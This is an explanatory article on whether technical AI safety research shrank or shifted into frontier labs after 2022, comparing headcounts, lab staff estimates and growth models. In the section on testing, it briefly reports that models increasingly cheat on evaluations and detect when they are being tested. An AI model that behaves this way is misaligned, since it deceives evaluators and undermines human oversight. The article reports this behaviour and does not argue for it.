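# Did technical AI safety work shrink or move into frontier labs after 2022? The headcounts and paper counts

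## What "shrank" and "moved into the labs" would mean

Technical AI safety research is scientific, engineering or conceptual work that aims to make advanced AI systems safe. Policy, public advocacy and field-building (the courses, fellowships and grants that bring newcomers in) are separate activities, though one organisation may do several of them. Policy work grew fast after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In one published headcount, non-technical safety work grew from about 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 to about 500 in 2025. During those years, some observers came to think that technical research had shrunk or moved into the companies building the most capable models.

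Whether the field shrank and whether it moved into the labs are separate questions, though people often make both claims together. A field can shrink without anyone joining a company, and companies can come to employ most of the people in a field even while it is growing both inside and outside them.

### The work and who does it

Much of the work is testing. Before a company releases a model, researchers may give it tasks that would be dangerous in the real world, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, a collection of comments from practitioners, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls these dangerous-capability evaluations a major focus of labs, governments and other researchers. The testing is getting harder. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that runs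 such evaluations, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models have started to cheat more and to detect when they are being evaluated. Testers then have to work out how a model would behave unobserved.

Nanda specialises in interpretability, which tries to establish what the activity inside a neural network represents. Other people harden models against jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions. An anonymous contributor to the same collection attributed part of the interest in jailbreaks to commercial motives and to commitments in the labs' safety policies. Sequent, a new organisation, does more theoretical work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described it as aiming for 40 to 80 full-time employees within a couple of years. Its founders doubt that the labs' experimental programmes can give confidence, before anyone trains a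 superintelligent system, that things will go well.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. All other technical safety research is non-lab work, including research by university groups, non-profits such as METR, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, start-ups and independent researchers.

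Technical AI safety has no agreed definition. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of argument about AI risk, remarks that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research from a machine-learning point of view. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also easier to sell. Titles can mislead too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) defines "AI governance research" as technical and applied safety and reliability research, so a reader who went by the title would classify a large set of technical papers as policy work.

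A dispute in mid-2026 illustrates how much the count depends on what qualifies as alignment work. The forum post *PSA* claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning ensuring that systems far more capable than people share human values or follow human instructions. It named only the Alignment Research Center (a theory non-profit), probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. It excluded capability evaluations, risk assessments and most "production alignment", the work of making current models behave well. One commenter replied that probably a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work, and that excluding the more incremental kind would stretch the definition. The post's authors later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they had no strong opinion on exactly where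 to draw the line.

The choice of definition affects the labs' apparent share of the field as well as the field's size. Most of the names on the short list are outside the labs, while production alignment happens largely inside them, so a narrow definition will tend to give the labs a small share and a broad one a large share. If the definition widens between two counts, the field may seem to have moved into the labs even if nobody changed jobs.

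### Why people came to see a decline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that took up the alignment problem around 2003, made the most visible turn from research to policy. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explains that MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and would probably rank policy and communications above research from then on. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. Bourgon recalls a US Senate forum that opened with a request for each participant's probability of doom. MIRI continued to support several technical research programmes, according to its newsletter.

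A dissenting note in Bourgon's update says that research remains MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. One reader predicted that MIRI would win little political influence but "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". If that reader was right, technical work would lose more people than MIRI's own staff, and the additional loss would be very hard to count because those people would never have started.

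The idea that companies absorbed the field rests on different observations, mainly about pay and access. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a "brain drain" of outside experts into AI companies. Median salaries for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics run from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the academic David Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to work on state-of-the-art models. But access varies within companies, according to the article, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

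Some of the people who move share the worry. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, even though he considers it a real concern that Anthropic may already be "sucking up too much of the AI safety community's talent". He says the concentration could encourage group-think, make people less willing to criticise the company, and keep talent where it is less useful than it would be elsewhere.

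Impressions of the field also depend on what people read. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* makes the reverse complaint, that LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the alignment discussion, barely addresses governance. It raises the possibility that just as much effort goes into governance on platforms its authors haven't found. Regular readers of LessWrong and of policy newsletters could easily disagree about which side of the field gets too little effort.

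Some talk of decline is about which problems researchers choose, not how many researchers there are. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that the large majority of safety researchers work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones that are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. A headcount can't settle whether this is right, because the same criticism could apply if the number of researchers doubled.

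### Three claims and the lab share

Let L be the number of technical safety researchers at frontier labs and N the number everywhere else. The total is T = L + N. The lab share is s = L/T. The loose talk of shrinking and moving then breaks into three claims:

- T fell: fewer people do technical safety research than before.
- s rose: the labs employ a larger part of those who do it.
- People left N for L: individuals who used to work outside the labs now work inside them.

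The table shows how five different events would change a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 of them in labs (a lab share of 20%).

| Event | L | N | T | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| 20 non-lab researchers move to labs | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Labs hire 30 newcomers to the field | 50 | 80 | 130 | 38% |
| 20 non-lab researchers leave for policy | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
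| 20 non-lab researchers move to labs and 20 newcomers replace them | 40 | 80 | 120 | 33% |
| Labs hire 20 newcomers to the field | 40 | 80 | 120 | 33% |

The labs' share of safety researchers can rise whether the field is growing, shrinking or staying the same size. If 20 of 100 researchers work in labs and another 20 move there, the share doubles to 40% and non-lab work loses a quarter of its researchers. If the labs instead hire 30 people from outside the field, such as new graduates or other machine learning engineers, the share rises to 38%, which is too close to 40% to distinguish in any real count. In that case, non-lab work keeps all 80 of its researchers and the field grows by 30%. If 20 non-lab researchers leave for policy, the share rises to 25% without the labs hiring anyone.

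The lab share, s = 1/(1 + N/L), depends only on the ratio of N to L. It rises whenever L grows by a larger percentage than N, even if both grow strongly. Suppose the labs go from 20 researchers to 60 while everyone else goes from 80 to 120. The lab share rises from 20% to 33%, even though the number of non-lab researchers has grown by 50%.

When a researcher leaves a university for a lab, N falls by one, L rises by one and T doesn't change. Migration into the labs, however large, therefore cannot by itself make the field smaller. Anyone who claims that the field shrank has to show that more people left technical safety research altogether than entered it.

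The last two rows of the table have identical totals, even though in one, 20 people moved into labs and newcomers took their old places, while in the other, nobody moved. Two headcounts taken some years apart can therefore show that the lab share rose, but not where the labs' new staff came from. Finding that out requires following individual careers.

Real careers don't always fit this scheme neatly. Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, where he investigated how much is at stake in work on transformative AI. If a counter treats that as conceptual safety research, he moves from N to L. If the counter instead groups Open Philanthropy with funders and policy bodies, L rises by one while N stays the same, and the field would seem to have gained a researcher. Several of the moves that Hashim lists raise the same difficulty, including those of three economists,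 two philosophy professors and a former White House adviser. Most definitions of N would exclude at least the economists and the adviser, so their moves to AI companies are weak evidence of a change in technical research outside the labs, though they may also affect independent criticism of those companies.

People also leave the labs. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, now runs the Alignment Research Center. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears of human extinction, and TheZvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes a growing group of lab employees who have quit in protest. The effect of a resignation on the figures depends on the person's old job and their next one. A safety researcher who goes from a lab to a non-profit research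 group lowers L and raises N. One who takes up campaigning lowers both L and T, and someone whose job at the lab was not safety research changes none of these numbers. Moves between labs don't change L either. *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* makes a case for a stronger safety department at Google DeepMind, but researchers who changed labs for that reason would leave L the same.

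### Numbers, shares, papers and effort

Technical research can also grow while its share of the AI safety field shrinks. If the field has 100 technical researchers and 25 policy specialists, technical people make up 80% of it. If technical research then grows to 150 people and policy to 100, the technical share drops to 60%, despite the 50 additional researchers. At conferences and in job listings, technical work could well seem to be shrinking. This may explain some of the talk of decline, though nobody can tell how much without the actual numbers.

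Headcount, paper counts and effort can also change by different amounts. If each of the 100 researchers in the earlier example published one paper a year, and the 20 who moved into labs stopped publishing, output would fall from 100 papers to 80 while headcount stayed at 100. A commenter on *PSA* points out that something similar does happen, because people who make the labs' production models more honest learn a good deal about supervising capable systems but do not publish it. Paper counts also miss some work outside the labs. Transformer reports that the time it takes to write papers deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon.

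Effort is harder to measure than either. An FTE count estimates it by adding up fractions of people's time. Ten engineers who each spend a tenth of their week on safety amount to one FTE, although a search for staff with safety in their job titles would find none of them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* published an outside estimate of safety staff at four labs, and Anthropic made a similar objection to it, saying that safety was embedded across its key teams and "not siloed into one function". The objection is reasonable in principle but also convenient, since the labs declined to provide their own figures. MIRI's turn to policy raises the same issue outside the labs, because staff who switch from research to communications stay on the payroll, and a count that treats everyone at a research institute as a researcher will miss the change.

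There are five kinds of published evidence. Some people list the organisations in the field and estimate how many researchers each has. Others search public profiles for safety staff at the labs. A third method sorts safety papers by the authors' employers, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* does for five companies and six American universities. A fourth measures how much of a lab's published research concerns safety. The fifth uses career records, which follow people from one job to the next and are the only direct evidence of whether researchers left non-lab work for the labs.

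## Headcounts built from lists of organisations

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer with an interest in AI safety, has published two headcounts of the field, both made by adding up estimates for each organisation. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) came out two months before ChatGPT, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) three years later. Together they cover almost exactly the period in which the field supposedly shrank or moved.

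McAleese found about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) doing technical AI safety research in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Sorted by employer, his entries put about 20% of the FTEs at frontier labs in 2022 and about 15% in 2025. On these figures, the total doubled and the labs' share fell, which contradicts both the claim that the work shrank and the claim that it moved into the labs. But the two lists cover somewhat different people, and the entries for the labs are among the least certain in both.

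### The 2022 count

McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes topics such as bias and self-driving car safety. He defined technical research as machine learning work or conceptual research directly related to that aim. He counted governance, policy and "meta-level" work, such as compiling the headcount itself, as non-technical. He counted research engineers and analysts as researchers, along with scientists.

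He ranked his four kinds of source by reliability: web pages that list an organisation's researchers, then answers from people who work there, then publications and forum posts, and last LinkedIn's staff numbers. For DeepMind, he counted the distinct authors on the papers that the company had tagged as safety research. For OpenAI, he had to decide himself which publications were about safety. Each row of his table has a best estimate, lower and upper bounds (meant as a 95% confidence interval) and a grade for how confident he was.

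The best estimates add up to 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203). He rounded these to 300 and 100.

McAleese got the range by adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. This makes it wider than a 95% interval for the total, because the total could be as low as 99 only if he had overestimated nearly every organisation. If the errors in different rows were independent, the usual rule (taking the square root of the sum of the squared margins) would give a range of roughly 200 to 375. The errors probably aren't fully independent, since one person made all the estimates from similar sources, and a habit of missing people would affect every row. Neither range allows for organisations he left out, and he warned that the true figures could be higher for that reason.

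The estimates for the labs are very uncertain. They are 20 researchers at DeepMind (5 to 60), 20 at OpenAI (5 to 50) and 15 at Anthropic (5 to 40), so the three together could have from 15 to 150. Anthropic's row is the only one in the technical table with a confidence grade of "Low".

The largest row, with 80 people, is a catch-all that McAleese called "Other". It covers independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and PhD students working on AI safety. He had originally counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. Thomas Kwa, a reader, checked who had written the year's top posts and found that four or five of them already belonged to organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in about six months and counted about 80 people who didn't fit in any other row.

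Readers' comments changed much of the table. The estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, fell from 30 researchers to 25. Its website then listed 40 people, 32 of them graduate students or interns, and McAleese doubted that all of them worked there full time. The estimate for MIRI fell from 15 to 10. Research groups in Prague and at Carnegie Mellon University joined the list as late as February 2023, so the "2022" count partly reflects early 2023.

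### The 2025 count

For the second count, McAleese found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and reports what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, also gave him data on organisations. McAleese made each estimate himself after looking at LinkedIn and the organisation's team page and published work. He called each figure "an intuitive guess" and gave no ranges this time.

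The result was 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. An earlier version of the post gave 620 and listed Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. When a commenter asked about this, McAleese said it was a mistake. The corrected table has one row for Apart, with 30 FTEs, compared with 4 in his 2022 count. The table has 66 active entries, not 67, and they add up to 604. It also lists three groups that closed in 2024, with 25 people between them: MIRI's technical research, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group at New York University.

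The definition had also widened. When a reader asked whether the count was limited to misalignment, McAleese answered that the largest group worked on empirical topics such as alignment of language models, jailbreaks and robustness, and that these also cover misuse. Some of the new entries are companies that sell security for AI systems, but they explain little of the growth, because the whole "AI security" category has only 21 FTEs.

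### Who employs the researchers

McAleese grouped his 2025 entries by research topic. Grouping both lists by employer instead gives these totals:

| Employer | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 55 | 90 |
| Universities | 68 | 135 |
| Non-profits | 48 | 253 |
| Government | 0 | 51 |
| Start-ups | 26 | 73 |
| Individuals | 80 | 2 |
| **All technical researchers** | **277** | **604** |
| All non-lab | 222 | 514 |
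| Lab share | 20% | 15% |

The next table shows each entry's category. Some of the smallest groups could count as either non-profits or start-ups, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has his own row, is also a professor. Reclassifying them would not change the division between lab and non-lab work.

| Employer | Entries in 2022 | Active entries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | DeepMind 20, OpenAI 20, Anthropic 15 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
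| Universities | CHAI 25, Future of Humanity Institute 10, Sam Bowman 8, Jacob Steinhardt 8, David Krueger 7, MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group 5, Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab 3, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) 2 | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger 15, David Bau 12, CHAI 10, MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group 10, Sharon Li 10, Yaodong Yang 10, Jacob Steinhardt 9, Vincent Conitzer 8, ACS 5, Harvard student team 5, Dawn Song 5, Tegmark Group 5, He He 4, Scott Niekum 4, Shi Feng 3 |
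| Non-profits | Redwood Research 12, Center for AI Safety 10, FAR 10, MIRI 10, Apart 4, Alignment Research Center 2 | METR 31, Apart 30, MATS 20, Apollo 19, Constellation 18, FAR 15, Transluce 15, LawZero 10, London Initiative for AI Safety 10, Redwood Research 10, Timaeus 8, Palisade 6, Center for AI Safety 5, Dovetail 5, Eleuther AI 5, Epoch AI 5, PIBBSS 5, Alignment Research Center 4, Geodesic 4, Aether 3, Cadenza 3, CaML 3, Contramont 3, Meaning Alignment Institute 3, Truthful AI 3, CORAL 2, Decode 2, Formation 2, Simplex 2, Luthien 1, Orthogonal 1 |
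| Government | none | UK AI Security Institute 50, ARIA 1 |
| Start-ups | Conjecture 10, GoodAI 10, Aligned AI 4, Encultured AI 2 | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10, Realm Labs 6, GoodAI 5, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4, Gray Swan 3, Lakera 3, Softmax 3, Virtue AI 3, Aligned AI 2 |
| Individuals | "Other" 80 | Stephen Byrnes 1, Roman Yampolskiy 1 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of researchers at the labs rose by 35 (64%), and the number elsewhere rose by 292 (132%). There were about four non-lab researchers for each one at a lab in 2022, and nearly six in 2025.

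Much of the growth outside the labs happened at organisations that did not exist in September 2022. In the 2025 list, the UK's AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs, METR 31, Goodfire (an interpretability start-up) 29 and Apollo Research (a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour) 19. Together, these four employ more technical safety researchers than all the labs on McAleese's list.

Anthropic accounts for most of the change among the labs, with 25 more people. DeepMind gained 10, OpenAI lost 5 and Meta entered the list with 5. McAleese's 2025 figure for Anthropic equals his upper bound for 2022, so the two estimates alone are weak evidence that the company's safety staff grew.

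Some of the non-lab people may not be doing research. MATS trains researchers, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety run shared offices and programmes, and Apart organises hackathons. These four organisations have 78 FTEs in the 2025 list. McAleese doesn't say how many are researchers and how many are programme staff, who would count as field-builders under most definitions. Excluding all 78 would still leave 436 people in non-lab work, about twice the 2022 non-lab total.

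### Where the two lists do not match

McAleese drew up a new list of organisations in 2025 rather than updating his earlier one, so the two totals can't easily be compared. The table below divides the non-lab researchers by which list their organisation is in. Vincent Conitzer's row in 2025 is counted as the same group as his Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon.

| Non-lab researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
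|---|---|---|
| 14 organisations in both lists | 112 | 138 |
| "Other" | 80 | no such row |
| 4 organisations active only in the 2022 list | 30 | 0 |
| 20 entries dating from 2022 or earlier, but only in the 2025 list | missing | 143 |
| Other entries dating from 2023 or later | 0 | 233 |
| Total | 222 | 514 |

The 14 non-lab organisations in both of McAleese's lists grew from 112 researchers in 2022 to 138 in 2025. Apart accounted for the whole increase, growing from 4 to 30, while the other 13 had a combined 108 in both years. The three labs in both lists grew from 55 to 85, which raised the labs' share of researchers at these 17 organisations from 33% to 38%. Anyone who judged the field by the organisations that were well known in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that the labs were pulling ahead.

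The lab share for the whole field fell because of organisations that appear only in the second list. Most of the people at these organisations work at places that opened in 2023 or later, and they are a real addition to non-lab work. The 143 people in the fourth row are harder to interpret because their organisations already existed in 2022, by McAleese's dates, but he did not include them in his technical table. The largest are Stanford's Center for AI Safety and MATS, with 20 people each, and Constellation, with 18. Some of their people were probably counted under "Other", which included MATS participants and PhD students. He presumably missed the rest in the first count, in which case part of the growth between the counts comes from better searching.

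Better searching can't explain all of the growth. Even if all 143 were already at work in 2022 and none of them was in "Other", the 2022 total would have been 420, and the field would still have grown by 44% to 604.

The "Other" row causes the opposite problem. The only individuals on the 2025 list are Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the 80 people counted under "Other" in 2022 may have joined organisations on the new list, and some may have left the field, but the 2025 method could not count new independent researchers or students outside the listed groups. The 2025 total is therefore too low by the 2022 standard. Leaving "Other" out of the 2022 count would make the growth look faster and raise the labs' starting share from 20% to 28%, so this mismatch does not cause the fall in lab share.

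### Growth curves from founding dates

Both posts also graph the field's growth over many years. McAleese had no headcounts for those years, so he calculated them from each organisation's current size and founding year, a method known as back-casting. He used a different calculation in each post.

Take an organisation that began in year *f* and has *n* researchers in year *c*, when McAleese makes his count. Its size in an earlier year *y* is:

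- in the 2022 model, *n* × (*y* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*), which is steady growth from zero;
- in the 2025 model, *n* in every year from *f* onwards.

For example, the 2022 data list DeepMind with 20 researchers and a founding date of 2012, so the first model's estimate for 2017, halfway between 2012 and 2022, is 10 researchers. The 2025 data list it with 30 researchers and a founding date of 2010, and the second model's estimate is 30 researchers in both 2010 and 2017.

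Neither is a record of what happened, but the 2025 model is especially unsuited to showing whether researchers moved into the labs, because it keeps each organisation's headcount constant for as long as it stays open. It gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers in 2021, the year the company began, and 40 in every year after that. McAleese counted 25 people at CHAI in 2022 and 10 in 2025, while Anthropic went from 15 to 40. The 2025 graph gives CHAI 10 people throughout and Anthropic 40, so it would look the same even if everyone who left CHAI had gone to Anthropic. The labs' total can rise only when a new lab opens, and every new non-profit lowers the labs' share.

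Applying the 2025 model to the year 2022 makes it possible to compare the back-cast with what McAleese counted at the time:

| | Counted in 2022 | Back-cast for 2022 | Counted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 55 | 85 | 90 |
| Non-lab | 222 | 301 | 514 |
| Total | 277 | 386 | 604 |
| Annual growth from then to 2025 | 30% | 16% | |

In the back-cast the labs add only five people in three years, all of them at Meta.

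McAleese reports that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. That rate comes from an exponential curve fitted to all the years from 2010 to 2025, so it depends mostly on back-cast figures. The two counts themselves, 277 and 604, give about 30% a year over three years (604/277 = 2.18, and the cube root of 2.18 is 1.30). The rounded totals of 300 and 600 give 26%.

The fitted rate is lower because the model overestimates the number of people in the early years. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then did what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, whereas the graph shows about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and gave the 30 people at DeepMind as an example of why. Reaching 604 people in 2025 takes growth of 27% a year from the model's 56 people in 2015, but 35% a year from 30 people.

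Another reader compared the 21% with growth in the companies' work on making AI more capable, which he thought was 30% to 40% a year, and concluded that safety was falling behind. With the 30% from the two counts instead, the gap would be much smaller or might not exist.

A third reader thought that the curve was levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September and the year's remaining organisations had yet to start. The curve would probably flatten at the end anyway, because all growth in this model comes from new organisations, which tend to be small. Organisations founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs in the list, those from 2024 have 83 and those from 2025 have 24. Growth in the last few years will look slow until these organisations have had time to hire.

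McAleese suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation starts with one person and grows steadily, much as he had done in 2022, though he noted that this would be inaccurate for organisations that grow quickly and then stop. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025, about 20% below the 604 he found. The rough match is mildly reassuring about the pace of growth, but his 2025 list of organisations was longer, which would have raised the result even if the field had grown exactly as predicted.

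### What readers disputed

A researcher at CHAI argued that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". He wrote that plenty of safety work goes on at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, and that he could vouch for this in academia. Some staff at safety organisations work on other things, which inflates the count, but he expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese "totally" agreed. In his example, the count leaves out someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

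The same reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with safety in their names. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 people, is the only clearly Chinese entry in the technical list. He also mentioned the "Responsible AI" centres at American universities, which might belong in the list depending on the definition. Adding these groups would increase the non-lab count, which would raise T and lower the lab share.

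He could check one number directly, McAleese's figure of 10 FTEs for CHAI, and his own estimate was 18. With that estimate, CHAI would have lost 7 people since 2022 instead of 15, but the bounds for 2022 were 5 to 50, so it may not have shrunk at all.

Other readers thought the figures for the labs were too low. One was surprised by how few technical safety researchers Anthropic and DeepMind had, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese explained that he had based his figures on the companies' research agendas and published output, and had included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating labs that were growing quickly, and that many staff might sometimes work on safety and add significantly to the effective total.

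This objection matters most for whether the field moved into the labs, because correcting for it would raise the lab share. A university group usually names all its members on a web page, the source McAleese trusted most. A company with thousands of employees rarely lists its safety staff, and those who do unpublished work on its products leave no papers to count. The method therefore probably misses a larger fraction of L than of the listed organisations in N. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports a Bloomberg columnist's later count of roughly 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, more than four times McAleese's 90.

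McAleese's first analysis put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at under 50, and his second put it at over 100. One reader argued that revisions to past years seemed always to go upwards, as they would if McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If that was still happening, the reader suggested, the current figure was probably too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, and that the switch to constant sizes had raised the estimates for earlier years.

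The switch explains most of the revision for 2016. The 2025 model has 108 researchers in 2016, and only 9 belong to entries missing from the 2022 model (GoodAI, Truthful AI and Yampolskiy). Nearly all the rest of the increase comes from counting DeepMind, OpenAI, CHAI and two university groups at their 2025 sizes in 2016.

The reader may still be right about an undercount, and the 143 people at organisations that McAleese overlooked in 2022 are better evidence for it. They equal about half of the 277 he counted then, which matches the lower end of the reader's range. The figure of 143 is probably an overestimate, because those organisations may well have been smaller in 2022 and some of their people may have been in "Other". Nobody will know whether he overlooked as many in 2025 until someone counts again. If he missed the same proportion both times, his growth rate is correct even though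 both totals are too low.

### Technical work beside policy work

The non-technical headcount grew much faster than the technical one. McAleese counted 86 non-technical people in 2022, which he rounded to 100, and about 500 in 2025. His 2025 table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, but his summary gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. Technical researchers fell from about 75% of the combined total in 2022 to about 55% in 2025, even though their number doubled.

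| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 604 | ×2.2 |
| Non-technical | 86 | about 500 | ×5.8 |
| Technical share | 76% | 55% | |

McAleese considered the technical figure more accurate because technical research is easier to define and he had spent more time on it. Part of the fivefold growth in non-technical work comes from a change in what he counted. In 2022 he was looking for non-technical researchers. A reader, Mauricio, objected that several think tanks had only a few people working on AI safety and proposed a total of about 55. McAleese lowered several entries in response, including the one for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from 10 to 4, and added others that readers had suggested.

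In 2025 McAleese also counted campaigners and officials. He lists 79 FTEs at groups he labels "advocacy", including 20 at Pause AI, and another 50 at the European AI Office. The Leverhulme Centre appears again, with 25. A staff member there commented that perhaps a quarter of those people work on topics relevant to the governance of highly advanced AI, which would be about 6, and McAleese said he could lower the figure. One reader was surprised that the policy organisations Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations were missing. The non-technical list also omits Anthropic, though it includes OpenAI and DeepMind.

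Even so, non-technical work almost certainly grew faster. The 12 organisations in both non-technical lists grew from 76 people to 166, or to about 147 using the lower figure for the Leverhulme Centre. The comparable technical organisations, including the labs, grew from 167 to 223. Organisations founded in 2023 or later add 195 non-technical staff. McAleese also found that the number of researchers who chose the label "AI governance" for their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025.

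His graphs give a different impression, because the constant-size assumption distorts the non-technical figures even more. It produces an estimate of 294 non-technical staff in 2022, more than three times the number he counted that year. This makes it seem that about 60% of the 2025 total was in place before ChatGPT. The curve still steepens around 2023, as McAleese noted, but one reader concluded from the graphs that governance had grown more slowly than technical safety, "even in the last 3 years".

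McAleese's two lists reflect MIRI's change of strategy. He counted 10 technical researchers there in 2022. In 2025 he marked its technical research as closed and listed MIRI in the non-technical table as an advocacy organisation with 5 FTEs. This slightly overstates the change, since MIRI continued to support some technical programmes. The reclassification removed 10 people from the technical total, which still rose by 327.

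## Counts of safety staff at the frontier labs

Besides McAleese's uncertain estimates, there are four published attempts to measure the labs' safety staff. A Bloomberg columnist commissioned a count in 2026, a Google DeepMind team described its own growth, a former OpenAI employee estimated how many colleagues had left, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent the companies a questionnaire. The labs very probably have more safety staff than in 2022, but the figures for the same lab can differ severalfold.

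### The Bloomberg count

The figure of 373 safety staff at four labs comes from Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Olson asked the labs for their own numbers, and when they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London.

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people working to make AI safe. That work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and making sure they don't drive users into psychosis. Glass.ai found 373 people doing it full time at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had an estimated 11,000 or more employees.

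Mentat summarised this as 3.4% of the workforce, which is correct for 373 of 11,000 employees (3.39%) but slightly too high if the labs employ more than 11,000. Mentat also gives figures of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These remain unconfirmed, because they are not in the column that Mint republished and Mentat names no other source for them. The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which has 119. Mentat also describes the counting method as undisclosed, although the column explains it.

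The method could have counted too many people or too few. Glass.ai deliberately searched broadly and included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people to report flaws). Bounty participants are usually not employees, so the 373 may include people who are not in the 11,000. A fellow with a permanent university post could also appear in someone else's count of non-lab researchers. The search would also miss safety researchers whose public profiles don't indicate their work, and Olson accepts that it probably missed some people at every company.

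OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told her that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic replied that 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees spend their working days reducing AI risks. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and still expanding, and xAI did not reply. The companies have an obvious interest in a higher number and could settle the matter by publishing their own counts. But they may well be right that Glass.ai missed people, especially if they count everyone whose job involves AI risk.

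Glass.ai has only one count, from March 2026, so its figures can't show whether safety staff grew. McAleese's estimate of 90 can't be used as an earlier count for comparison. It dates from only six months before, and the labs are very unlikely to have quadrupled their safety staff in that time, so most of the gap must come from the different definitions and search methods.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own team

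The best first-hand evidence of growth comes from *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on existential risk from AI grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% between January and August 2024.

A reader asked how large that made it, and the reply was that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. According to the reply, the growth rates used one arbitrary boundary, but others would probably have given similar rates.

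Growth of 39% and then 37% multiplies the team's size by 1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90, so a team of 30 to 50 in August 2024 would have had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. McAleese's estimate of 20 for 2022 is near the middle of that range.

His later estimate, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, looks less accurate. It lists 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind in September 2025, the bottom of the range the team had given a year earlier. If the team grew by another 38% in that year, it would have had between 41 and 69 people. The estimate of 30 is probably too low unless the team stopped growing, but nobody has published its growth rate after August 2024.

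The team is also only part of the company's safety organisation. At the time of the 2024 post, Anca Dragan's department included Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the company's current models, and a group that worked on aligning AI with many different values and viewpoints. The range of 30 to 50 excludes people who worked on present-day safety or on robustness against deliberate attacks.

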